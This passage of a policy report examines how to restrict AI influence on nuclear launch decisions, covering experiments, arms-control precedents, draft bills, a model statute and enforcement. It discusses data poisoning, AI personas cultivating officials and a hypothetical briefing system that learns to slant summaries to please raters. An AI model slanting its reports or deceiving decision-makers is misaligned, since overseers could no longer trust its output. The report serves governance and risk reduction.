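| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

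In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the human-controlled one. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when they could not reason or bargain with the decision-maker. The MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was automated and unprecedented.

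For the MPs, making a nuclear threat explicit affected its credibility more than automating it did. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also reports reactions to a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use after that warning at 34.3 per cent. Their estimate was about four points higher after the explicit threats, whether or not a computer was in charge.

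These results come from a hypothetical crisis, and none of the participants commanded nuclear forces. The scenario also removed the main difficulty for a real government, which is convincing its enemy that the system exists and is switched on. The experiments are better evidence that a leader could be tempted to automate than that automation would work. But even a modest expected advantage could make a government reluctant to promise human control, or to let others check that it was keeping the promise.

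Automation could also increase the value of a ban on forging warning data. In Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, a forged radar track could cause a launch before any officer could question it. Russia would want to protect its sensors from forgery because an unintended launch could lead to its own destruction, and NATO would want the same because its members would be the targets. The two sides could agree not to tamper with warning data even if they could not agree on whether a human or a machine should make the launch decision.

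### What Cold War rivals agreed not to do

The United States and the Soviet Union made several limited agreements. Each side continued to threaten the other but gave up or reported certain actions that could have led to war by mistake.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after a long message from Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis had taken about twelve hours to reach Washington and be translated. The hotline gave each side a faster way to explain itself and let it be fairly sure who had sent a message. It carried written text, which gave leaders time to translate and think, and each government supplied the code tapes that the other used to read its messages. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used it to explain the movements of American warships in the Mediterranean. Verified channels are more valuable now that software can imitate a leader's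 voice, but a hotline authenticates only the messages sent over it and offers no protection against a fake video on the news.

The accidents agreement of September 1971 deals more directly with warning systems. Under Article 3, each side must notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or related communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement, which has no expiry date, also requires each side to maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use and to give advance notice of missile launches that will cross its borders towards the other.

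Both sides gained a chance to deny or explain an incident before the other acted on it. Moscow had a further interest because its negotiators in the arms talks of the time worried that a third nuclear power, meaning China, might provoke a war between the two. The duty in Article 3 applies regardless of who causes the interference, so a state can report a problem without accusing the other side. This would be useful if an AI operation caused the interference, since its source may take weeks to identify.

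Article 3 requires notice of interference but does not forbid it. Giving notice tells a possible attacker that the victim has detected the interference, so an intelligence service might argue against it. The article covers warning systems and communications, not people. It would not cover personas that fed false reports to a leader's aides unless they also affected the warning network.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, the satellites and other monitoring systems each side lawfully used to check compliance. They also promised not to impede this monitoring through deliberate concealment. The treaty protected American monitoring of a closed country and gave the Soviet Union assurance about American forces without requiring it to admit foreign inspectors,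 whom it regarded as spies.

The ABM Treaty's promise about concealment is a useful answer to the deterrence objection. Hiding weapons is a common form of military deception, yet two rivals gave up part of it because both needed to know certain facts, while remaining free to hide almost everything else. But the treaty protected monitoring systems when they were verifying compliance, so it is doubtful how far it covered a satellite's role in early warning. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. New START contained a similar ban on interference, which lapsed with the rest of that treaty in February 2026.

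Two other agreements regulated how forces behaved near each other. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea forbids ships from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's vessels. The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities covers interference with command and control networks that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment, but only in peacetime and when the two forces are close together. A forged missile warning is a kind of simulated attack, and it works by interfering with a command network. Governments considering a ban on forged warnings could therefore present it as an extension of these agreements.

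All of these agreements regulated acts that navies, air forces and technicians could recognise. It is much harder to tell whether a persistent online acquaintance is a persona run by a foreign state, or whether a false intelligence report is deliberate or a mistake. The precedents therefore support a ban on tampering with warning data and crisis channels more strongly than a ban on manipulating people.

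### Current proposals

The proposal that comes closest to banning such deception is the Future of Life Institute's prohibition on "offensive AI capacities". It grew out of meetings between 2022 and 2024 among experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which diplomats call the P5. Its main clause would bar each party from building or using AI applications in NC3 systems to deliberately harm or disrupt another party's nuclear capabilities, or to gain access to them without permission. The parties would also promise:

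- not to use AI to manipulate data in NC3 systems about the status or readiness of nuclear forces
- not to deliberately create or distribute poisoned datasets, which teach an AI system to make mistakes
- not to carry out cyberattacks on NC3 systems or critical crisis channels
- to avoid AI systems that might start a pre-emptive strike on their own because of a prediction

The first and third promises would cover much of the danger from false warnings. A ban on poisoned datasets would also help with slanted briefings, if a foreign state had slanted them by tampering with training data. States would give up more under these promises than under the ban on forged warnings in the earlier table, because a complete ban on cyberattacks would also prevent them from disabling an enemy's command system during a war.

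The wording also leaves gaps. "AI applications in NC3 systems" could mean only the AI in a state's own command network, which would exempt an intelligence service's influence software. Personas that cultivate a leader's aides do not clearly harm "nuclear capabilities", even though the proposal lists manipulating people in the nuclear chain as a way for hackers to obtain sensitive information. The intent requirement would also exclude an AI system that spread false reports without its government's knowledge.

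The proposal separately recommends a joint P5 declaration that humans will remain responsible for nuclear decisions, including the decision-support and communication systems. This declaration would be broader than the US–China statement of 2024. The institute thinks it is achievable because the five states have already made similar statements individually or in small groups. The institute is less hopeful that they will agree on the whole framework, and lists ten obstacles, including secrecy, mutual distrust and fear of losing a strategic edge.

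*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), similarly doubts that states will agree to blanket bans on AI capabilities, because they want the advantages. It therefore suggests regulating behaviour, as the 1972 and 1989 agreements do. It also proposes hotlines for incidents involving AI, public declarations of national policy, and a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. That ban might have to include vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, since a state could otherwise avoid it by calling a system conventional.

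The ban on autonomous systems may be the easiest to agree on, because Su and colleagues believe that nobody operates such a system yet. It would also remove the temptation that Schwartz and Horowitz identify. But it would do little about influence on human decision-makers, since it concerns machines that act without them. The hotlines would help more, because a leader who saw a video of a rival announcing an attack could ask the rival about it, if the rival took the call. Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call with China's defence minister after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

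### Where states could agree

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons longest under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In November 2026 its members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on such weapons by 2028. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules, and that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can stop an agreement.

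Those talks are a poor place for a rule about nuclear influence. They concern conventional weapons that select and attack targets, whereas the problem here is how AI affects what people believe before they give an order. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* observes that the nuclear risks of decision-support systems have received noticeably less attention in efforts to regulate autonomous weapons. Adding these risks to the talks would give the most reluctant states another reason to object.

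The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so it can keep the subject on the agenda, but no nuclear-armed state voted for its resolution on AI in nuclear command. According to Su and colleagues, some officials from states without nuclear weapons said in private that promising human control might appear to legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. This concern led the United States to drop the principle of human control from the declaration on military AI that it asked other states to endorse in 2023. A ban on forged warnings would be less open to this objection, because it does not imply that any decision to launch is acceptable.

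The P5 could issue a joint declaration without anyone else's consent. They issued one on 3 January 2022, committing themselves to avoiding nuclear war, but Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and nuclear threats followed. Another general statement would probably have as little effect. The group also excludes India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The official P5 talks on nuclear risk did not cover AI when the Future of Life Institute published its framework.

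Agreements between two rivals look more promising. Su and colleagues also see the most short-term potential in risk-reduction talks between two or a few states. The United States and Russia no longer have a treaty that limits their nuclear forces, and Schwartz and Horowitz blame Russia for most of New START's collapse. A replacement would have to deal with warhead numbers, inspections and the growth of China's arsenal, which they describe as likely to grow from about 600 to 1,500 warheads by 2035. A promise not to forge warnings could avoid all three subjects. The two governments could attach it to the 1971 agreement, although there is little sign that either is seeking this.

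The United States and China already have a joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as was known, Trump had not withdrawn from it. But the two countries lack the long record of accident agreements that Washington has with Moscow. China also has reason to be cautious because it relies heavily on mobile missile launchers that survive by staying hidden. It would resist any rule that required it to reveal their locations, but it might be more willing to protect warning systems and crisis calls from forgery, since neither commitment would expose a launcher.

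India and Pakistan may have the most urgent need for a hotline for AI incidents. Su and colleagues think one could be particularly relevant there, and note that deepfakes and other AI-generated disinformation spread during the two countries' armed conflict in May 2025. In 2007 India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other immediately of nuclear-weapon accidents that could create a risk of war. But when an unarmed Indian cruise missile accidentally flew into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once, and India took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly. A new promise to report suspected forgeries would help only if both governments were willing to contact each other within minutes.

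## How a restriction could be drafted

A legislature, or two rival governments, could restrict AI influence with any of three kinds of rule. A ban on conduct forbids people to use AI to manipulate or deceive a protected decision-maker. A ban on functions forbids the use of software for a particular job, such as recommending whether to use nuclear weapons, even when no one is manipulated or deceived. Procedural duties allow the software but regulate how its output reaches the decision-maker. For example, staff might have to disclose which material came from AI, state how uncertain it is, include conflicting evidence, seek confirmation from another source and keep logs.

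### What each design would cover

A ban on conduct can apply to foreign agents, private companies and a state's own officials without restricting honest advice. But a prosecutor has to show what someone knew or intended, so the ban does not cover mistakes.

A ban on functions such as recommending a course of action is easier to apply than a ban on manipulation, because an officer can tell whether software has recommended a strike without deciding whether the recommendation was manipulative. But it would prohibit software from urging a president to wait during a false alarm. Software can also influence a decision without recommending anything. A summary that listed only the evidence that an attack was under way could be as persuasive as an explicit recommendation to retaliate.

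Procedural duties can deal with honest errors, but they take time. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026) that people must be able to check what decision-support software claims to have detected, judge its recommendations and reject its advice. They doubt that AI would give leaders more time after an attack warning, because even a very accurate system makes rare mistakes, and checking its output would take up some or all of the time it saved. If they are right, a military that adopts AI for its speed will have a strong reason to resist these duties.

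The table applies the three designs to the six hypothetical cases. Case E is the only one that a good rule should not restrict, because deterrence depends on open threats.

| Case | Ban on manipulation or deception | Ban on generated recommendations | Duties of procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: military software ranks strike options | Does not apply, unless someone rigged the ranking | Applies if a ranking counts as a recommendation | Staff must disclose the software and its criterion |
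| B: a warning summary omits a dissenting sensor by mistake | Does not apply | Does not apply, because the summary recommends nothing | Apply |
| C: foreign AI personas cultivate a leader's aides | Applies | Does not apply, because the personas are outside the official chain | Do not bind the foreign service |
| D: a leader consults a commercial chatbot | Does not apply, unless someone rigged the chatbot | Applies only if it binds the leader or the company | Apply only if staff reuse the answer |
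| E: a rival openly sends AI-written deterrent messages | Does not apply | Does not apply, if the ban covers only the state's own systems | At most, staff label the message |
| F: an AI system slants its briefings | Does not apply, because nobody intended the slant | Applies only to a slanted recommendation | Apply, but may not reveal the slant |

No single design covers all five of the other cases. Procedural duties work best inside the official chain, and only the ban on conduct covers the foreign personas. Requiring aides to report their contacts would help a little. American officials with security clearances already have to report certain continuing relationships with foreigners, but an aide would see no reason to report a persona that posed as an American.

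In case D, a legislature could require companies to make their chatbots refuse to recommend nuclear use. But a company usually cannot tell a president from a novelist or a student. Refusing everyone would block war games and ordinary discussion to protect a handful of people.

Careless wording could also make the ban on recommendations apply to case E. A message from a rival's AI system that says "do not launch, or we will retaliate" is literally a generated recommendation on nuclear use. If the ban covered every such text that reached a president, staff would have to withhold the threat from the person it was meant to deter.

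### When nobody intends the influence

Case F is the hardest to draft for. Suppose a supplier trains briefing software on ratings from officers, who tend to prefer briefings that sound decisive. The software learns to leave out qualifications, so its summaries make the evidence for an attack look stronger than it is. The officers wanted clear writing and the supplier wanted satisfied customers, so neither would violate a ban on knowing deception.

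A required statement of uncertainty may also be slanted if the same software writes it. A duty to show dissenting evidence helps only if a person or a separate system looks for that evidence, and a log helps expose a slant only if someone compares it with the original data.

A restriction could also make a named person answerable for whatever the software does. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, would hold a designated commander accountable regardless of how much AI contributed to choosing a target. This would correct a bad incentive described by Amoroso and colleagues, which is that officers risk personal blame if they override the software and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the software if they follow it. But commanders cannot correct a bias that nobody can detect, so they would also need a way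 to check the software for bias.

A rule could instead require fault to punish anyone, but only evidence of a consistent slant to take the software out of use. The military could then withdraw the software without proving what anyone intended or deciding whether software can have intentions. It would need a replacement ready, because withdrawing a warning tool during a crisis could itself be dangerous.

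### How far American bills would go

Several American bills would limit AI in nuclear command. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* is the narrowest. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would also ban AI from choosing targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee included its own ban in its draft of the annual defence act in June 2026, but left out the ban on targeting. That wording may not be final, since the committee released a negotiated text of the act on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

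The last column of the table is an inference from the wording of each text.

| Text | Forbidden use of AI | Could AI still recommend a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill | Executing the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon | Yes |
| Senate committee's draft | The decision to initiate a launch or detonation | Yes |
| Gillibrand's bill | Selecting nuclear targets, or executing a launch or detonation | Yes |
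| Schiff's bill | Removing a human from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions | Yes, if a human stays involved |

None of these texts bans AI-generated recommendations. Gillibrand's bill allows AI to support "recommendations" but not to replace accountable human judgement. It also lists "target recommendation" for lethal operations separately from the selection of nuclear targets, which suggests that software could propose nuclear targets as long as a person chose them. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, a critic named González calls it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military from using AI.

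### A model text

The text below is an illustration that combines the three designs in the form of a national statute. No government has proposed it.

1. Protected decision-makers are the people who can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the officials whose duties include advising them on nuclear use, assessing warnings of attack, or passing on or carrying out the order.
2. This law applies, in peace and war, to any decision to use, withhold, prepare or stop the use of nuclear weapons, and to the assessments and advice on which the decision directly rests.
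3. A covered system is software that classifies, ranks, summarises, generates or recommends, whether it learns from data or follows fixed rules.
4. To influence a covered decision, nobody may use a covered system to (a) fabricate evidence about whether an attack is under way, or (b) deceive a protected decision-maker about who is communicating with them. (c) No official may give the holder of launch authority a covered system's recommendation on whether to use nuclear weapons, unless the holder asks for it.
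5. A person breaches clause 4 only by acting knowingly. If a covered system repeatedly misrepresents the evidence the state holds, by statement, emphasis or omission, the armed forces must stop using it for covered decisions until they have corrected it, whatever anyone intended.
6. Clause 4 does not apply to (a) messages that a government sends in its own name, including threats; (b) news, research, argument or satire that does not pose as official information; (c) exercises and tests that the responsible commander has approved; or (d) estimates of whether a warning is real.
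7. Anyone who uses a covered system's output in an assessment for a covered decision must (a) name the system; (b) state how uncertain the output is, and what chance of attack it assumes before the alarm; (c) show any sensor or analyst that disagrees; (d) say whether a source that shares neither sensor nor model confirms it; and (e) keep a log of the inputs and output.
8. Anyone who works with a covered system and discovers tampering, or an error under clause 5, must warn its users at once and report to an independent inspector within 72 hours.

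### Whom and what the text covers

Clause 1 protects advisers, warning teams and launch crews as well as the president. If it protected only the holder of launch authority, it would not cover case C, in which the personas target aides. Protecting everyone who works with nuclear weapons, however, might turn an ordinary dating scam against a missile mechanic into a nuclear offence. Gillibrand's bill takes a similar approach by requiring an identified decision-maker or "chain of decision-makers" for each high-consequence use of AI. Because these posts are partly secret, outsiders may not know who holds them, so "knowingly" in clause 5 should include knowledge of the target's role.

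The phrase "directly rests" in clause 2 limits the law to material close to the decision. If the law covered anything that might inform a nuclear decision, it would apply to almost every intelligence report on Russia or China. A narrower version might apply only after a government declared an alert, but the personas in case C could have their effect before then, and planners may discard options months earlier. The clause adapts the 2022 formula on "informing and executing" decisions, which Schiff's bill also uses. The clause also names preparation, so it covers an order to disperse bombers, which the US–China statement leaves out.

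Clause 3 includes software with fixed rules because old programs can omit a sensor too. A definition that required training on large datasets would exclude much existing warning software. The three senators' bills use a definition from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set.

Under the broad definition, a label with only the words "AI contributed" would appear on almost every briefing, because nearly every warning passes through some software, and officers would soon ignore it. Clause 7 therefore requires staff to name the system. A label such as "summary by a language model, radar data not included" would give a president much more information.

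### What the text forbids

The first two prohibitions in clause 4 name two specific acts instead of using the word "manipulate". The closest published model is the Future of Life Institute's proposed promise between governments not to manipulate data in NC3 systems. A broader version could forbid all manipulation, in language like that of the EU's AI Act, and would cover an adviser who used AI to exploit a president's fears. But it would also bring back the disputes over how to define manipulation and more of the free-speech problems. A narrower version would keep only the ban on fabricated evidence, so it would not cover a persona that sent an aide true articles under a false name.

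Drafters could also borrow a provision in Schiff's bill that would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to detect or infer a person's emotional state. The provision appears among limits on surveillance, but read literally it would also stop briefing software from measuring a president's stress and adjusting its wording to match. Drafters could thus rule out one method of manipulation without having to define the term.

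The limited ban on recommendations in clause 4(c) depends on the exception in clause 6(d). Software could report to the president that a satellite alarm was probably a sensor fault, but it could not give unprompted advice to wait. The exception keeps much of AI's potential benefit in a false alarm. However, the distinction between estimates and recommendations is thin, because an estimate that takes a president past the threshold for retaliating is close to a recommendation. Banning such estimates too would be more consistent but could increase the risk of a mistaken launch.

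Clause 5 treats intent and effect separately. Schiff's bill forbids certain uses of AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of removing a human from the chain of decision-making. "Outcome" would cover an accidental removal, but the bill would not cover case F, because the slanted briefings leave every human in place. If the model text depended entirely on intent, nobody would have to withdraw the software in case F. Punishing people for outcomes alone would make it an offence for an officer to unknowingly forward a faulty summary, and colleagues might start to hide mistakes.

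The exceptions in clause 6 also need limits. Without any exceptions, the law would forbid commanders to train crews with simulated attacks, but exempting every activity that a government authorises would let a military office slant its own briefings to the president. Even approved exercises can be mistaken for real attacks. In November 1979, data from a test scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet attack. A directive under the law should therefore require staff to keep exercise data separate from operational systems.

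### What the duties would require in practice

Clause 7 is the longest because it has to work both in a crisis that lasts days and in a briefing that lasts one minute. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 40-word statement of sources, uncertainty and dissent would take 16 seconds, more than a quarter of the STRATCOM commander's briefing on Blair's timeline. Standard phrases could shorten the statement, and the system could create the log automatically. A narrower law could suspend the first four duties during an attack warning, but that is when a missing sensor reading is most dangerous.

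The duty to state an assumed chance of attack needs careful wording. A drafter might prefer to require the historical base rate, but no nuclear missile attack has ever occurred, so the record alone would put the chance at zero. Suppose that *n* similar and independent alarms have all been false. The largest share of real alarms, *p*, that is still reasonably consistent with this record at the 95 per cent level satisfies:

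(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately *p* = 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 false alarms, as many as 1 per cent of alarms could therefore still be real. That figure applies only to the conditions in which the earlier alarms occurred, and an alarm during a war is much more likely to be real. For this reason, under the model text, staff would state their assumption so that an adviser can challenge it.

A duty to seek confirmation from a source that does not use AI might be impossible to meet, because the broad definition in clause 3 covers even a radar's filtering software. Clause 7(d) instead specifies an independent source, because the danger is that one fault affects both reports. It requires staff only to say whether confirmation exists. A stricter version would forbid a briefing until confirmation arrived, which could use up most of the president's seven minutes.

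Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, proposes a different check, which would require people to translate the output of early-warning systems before it entered the systems used for nuclear decisions. The translators could notice a strange result, but only if they saw the original data and had time to question it. Guerra acknowledges that human involvement may otherwise become perfunctory approval.

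Two of the bills contain similar but weakly worded duties. Under Schiff's bill, tests "may" examine whether operators have time to reject a recommendation, so testers could skip that question. Gillibrand's bill would require that decision-makers get the information they need to understand significant outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible". The duty would therefore be weakest for the most opaque models, whose outputs people need the most help understanding. A stricter text could forbid the military to use a model for covered decisions if decision-makers could not be given that information.

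Gillibrand's bill is the closest precedent for a reporting requirement. It would apply to suppliers of frontier AI models, which are large general-purpose models that the defence secretary designates as significant for national security. Contracts would require these suppliers to report within 72 hours any poisoned data or foreign attempts to gain improper influence. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour, including deception by the model. The secretary would then have another seven days to notify Congress.

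These provisions could cover case F without proof of intent, but a supplier could take a week to report the slant while officers kept relying on the briefings. The supplier of a small program that classifies missile tracks might have no duty to report, because the program is not a frontier model. Clause 8 therefore covers all suppliers and requires an immediate warning to users, with a full report to follow. A broader version could require notice to a rival government, as the 1971 accidents agreement does when interference could create a risk of nuclear war.

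### Matching the rules to legal instruments

The clauses need more than one kind of legal instrument. A treaty can bind a rival state but takes a long time to negotiate. Technical detail can go in a contract, which binds only the company that signs it.

| Instrument | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Ban on forged attack warnings and false identities on crisis channels | Needs a rival's consent |
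| Parallel declarations | Promises that AI will not recommend nuclear use | No legal force |
| Statute | Offences under clause 4, duties of staff, an independent inspector | Little practical reach over foreign services |
| Military directive | Wording of briefings, testing, separation of exercise data | A later government can withdraw it |
| Procurement contract | Testing, notice of model changes, incident reports | Ends with the contract |

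Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a binding treaty on military AI, but because relations between the major powers are poor, they suggest putting the same principles into national doctrine and manuals instead. If enough states did so, their practice might help create customary law. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The duties in clause 7 are examples of such safeguards, but a treaty would probably have to state them in general terms, because no nuclear state will publish its briefing procedures.

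Clause 4(a) would also have to be narrower in a treaty. It protects a president from false evidence in either direction, but rivals are more likely to agree to ban only forged warnings of an attack.

Guerra observes that keeping human control as executive policy gives Washington a concession to offer China, but thinks a statute would be more stable across administrations and could itself build confidence. Even a statute can be weak if Congress words it weakly. The 2024 provision on nuclear safeguards is labeled only a "Sense of Congress" in its heading, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The earlier Block Nuclear Launch bill had 25 co-sponsors, five of them Republicans, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. It relied instead on Congress's power to withhold money. Withholding money works well for systems the government has to buy,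 but an official can paste a free chatbot's answer into a memo without spending anything.

### Whether Congress may regulate a president's advice

The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, but it gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for their "Government and Regulation". No court seems to have ruled on whether Congress may regulate the software that informs a nuclear decision. The answer probably depends on whether a rule governs the staff and equipment that Congress provides or the president's own judgement.

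Congress already controls parts of the nuclear forces in detail. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, every annual defence act since fiscal year 2017 has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles. The act for fiscal year 2026 wrote that minimum into the permanent US Code. This precedent supports rules about which systems the military buys and how it tests them, but it is weaker support for rules about advice, because the number of missiles does not determine what anyone tells the president.

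A better precedent for clause 7 is a 1986 law that reformed the Pentagon. If another member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff submits a dissenting view, the chairman must present it to the president along with the chairman's own advice. The chairman must also have procedures to keep the dissent from unduly delaying that advice. Congress has regulated military advice to the president in this way for forty years, and clause 7 would extend the same idea to machines by requiring that conflicting sensor data be shown.

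The Supreme Court has been more cautious about laws that affect whom a president may consult. *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) concerned a statute that imposes openness requirements on outside advisory groups. Partly to avoid a constitutional conflict, the Court read the statute narrowly and held that it did not cover the American Bar Association's advice on judicial nominees. Three justices would have held that applying it to that advice was unconstitutional, because the Constitution gives the power to nominate judges to the president alone.

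If a president defied a statute, a court would probably start with Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the case that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its lowest when the president acts against the will of Congress. The president can then win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Lawyers for the president would argue that choosing what to consider before ordering a strike is part of commanding the military. Congress could reply that requiring labels and logs still leaves the president free to make any choice.

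On this reasoning, the duties in clause 7 are the safest part of the model text. A rule stopping STRATCOM from giving the president an AI recommendation even on request would be much more vulnerable, because the Constitution also lets presidents demand written opinions from the heads of departments. Clause 4(c) therefore allows such recommendations when the president asks for them. This exception weakens the ban, since a president who likes the software can request its advice every time, but the staff would at least have to name the system and show any disagreement. A law forbidding the president to consult a private chatbot would be the hardest to defend.

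A ban on automated launch raises a different problem because a president who wanted an automatic system for retaliation would see it as a limit on how to command the forces. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026) instead presents the senator's bill as protecting presidential power, arguing that the decision should stay "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". Congress could also refuse to fund an automatic system, which would make the ban easier to defend.

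Loose drafting could create an unintended conflict with the president's authority. Schiff's bill would give a designated commander, who must be a commissioned officer, "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force" for the weapons it covers. The bill does not exempt nuclear weapons, so if a missile with AI-recommended targets counted as a semi-autonomous weapon, it could appear to place an officer's judgement above the civilian president's. A single sentence preserving the president's sole authority would solve this.

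### Supplier terms and the dispute of 2026

A company can also restrict what the military does with its software, but such terms can be fragile, as a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showed. According to Fortune (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Anthropic to permit the use of its models for "any lawful purpose". He threatened to cancel the company's $200 million contract and label it a supply-chain risk. That label would stop military contractors from using Anthropic's models in their defence work or, on a broader reading, at all.

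Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the Pentagon's request on 26 February. In a statement quoted in NTD's *Anthropic Rejects Pentagon's Request in AI Safeguards Dispute*, he said that the company's defence contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and should not include them now. He also said that the Pentagon had threatened to force the company to remove its safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry.

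In a post quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or weapons that operated without human involvement. But he insisted on use for "all lawful purposes" and said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should set the limits than about the uses they described.

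ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that Parnell gave the company until 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February. Anthropic did not give in. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. In a post quoted by Built In, Hegseth said that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter was narrower and covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts. He called the designation legally unsound and said that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

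A contract term that forbade advice on nuclear weapons could cause the same conflict, although neither of the two disputed uses was such advice. A military that objected could change suppliers, so the restriction would last only if every capable company insisted on it. The Pentagon also reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. Contracts are better suited to requiring suppliers to help the military use the software well, such as by reporting a slant in a model, giving notice before an update changes its behaviour, or disclosing how they trained it.

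The wording of the statute also matters more when a contract allows "all lawful purposes." Such a contract would permit AI-generated recommendations on nuclear use unless a law prohibited them. If Congress banned them, every contract with that phrase would exclude them without any company having to negotiate.

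## Detecting breaches and enforcing the rule

A ban on forged warnings or slanted briefings will restrain few people if nobody can detect a breach and act on it. An enforcer would have to notice the influence, trace it to a source, prove that it changed a decision, find someone to hold responsible and impose a consequence that matters to them. Governments have not solved these problems even for simpler promises. Kimball (2026) points out in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the principle of keeping a human in the loop still has no agreed accountability mechanisms.

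### Noticing the influence and tracing its source

Breaches are hard to detect because a slanted briefing looks like any other. An officer cannot tell from a summary that it omits a radar, and an aide who writes to an AI persona thinks they have made a friend. Automation bias makes detection harder still. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that systems advising commanders may also drift over time in ways their operators cannot detect.

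Nuclear command also offers few chances to compare an assessment with what happened. If software mistakes a satellite glitch for a missile, the error is clear within half an hour. But if it rates a rival as willing to attack and no attack comes, the software may have been wrong or the rival may have changed its mind. Lin (2025), in the Texas National Security Review's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, considers AI poorly suited to judging intent, partly because a system is hard to evaluate without a clear right answer. Logs would help an inspector check official briefings, but not a president's private conversation with a chatbot.

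Someone who notices a slant must then find its cause. A foreign service may have poisoned the training data, an insider may have altered the code, or the supplier may have rewarded the software for sounding decisive. Any of these could cause the same radar reading to go missing. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the training data, the software version and the instructions that staff gave it, and only the supplier may hold some of these. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts in its study suggested standards for tools that prove where data came from.

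Foreign operations are harder to trace because the operators can plant false clues. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics with malware containing clues that pointed to North Korea. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Investigators would not have that long in a nuclear crisis, and a third country might forge a warning to make two rivals blame each other. Establishing legal responsibility requires even more evidence. Under the test that the International Court of Justice applied in the Nicaragua case, a state is responsible for the acts of a private group only if the state had "effective control" over the operation.

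Discovering poisoned data can also help the attacker. Wehsener and colleagues describe a "liar's dividend", in which poisoned data leads to paralysis or unintended escalation. Officers who learn that one warning feed is corrupt may stop believing the others, including the one that shows no attack.

### Proving that it changed a decision

Even if investigators traced a slanted briefing to its source, they would struggle to show that it caused the president's order. The president would also have listened to advisers, watched the news and already held opinions, and nobody can rerun the decision with a balanced briefing.

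An experiment is the closest substitute. Suppose investigators give 100 officers the slanted briefing and another 100 a corrected one. In the first group, 40 recommend retaliation, compared with 25 in the second. If the slant never dissuaded anyone, it accounts for 15 of the 40 recommendations, or 37.5 per cent. Even this large effect would fall short in a civil court, which usually requires proof that something more likely than not caused the harm. A criminal court would require much stronger proof. The experiment would also have tested officers in a room rather than the president in a crisis.

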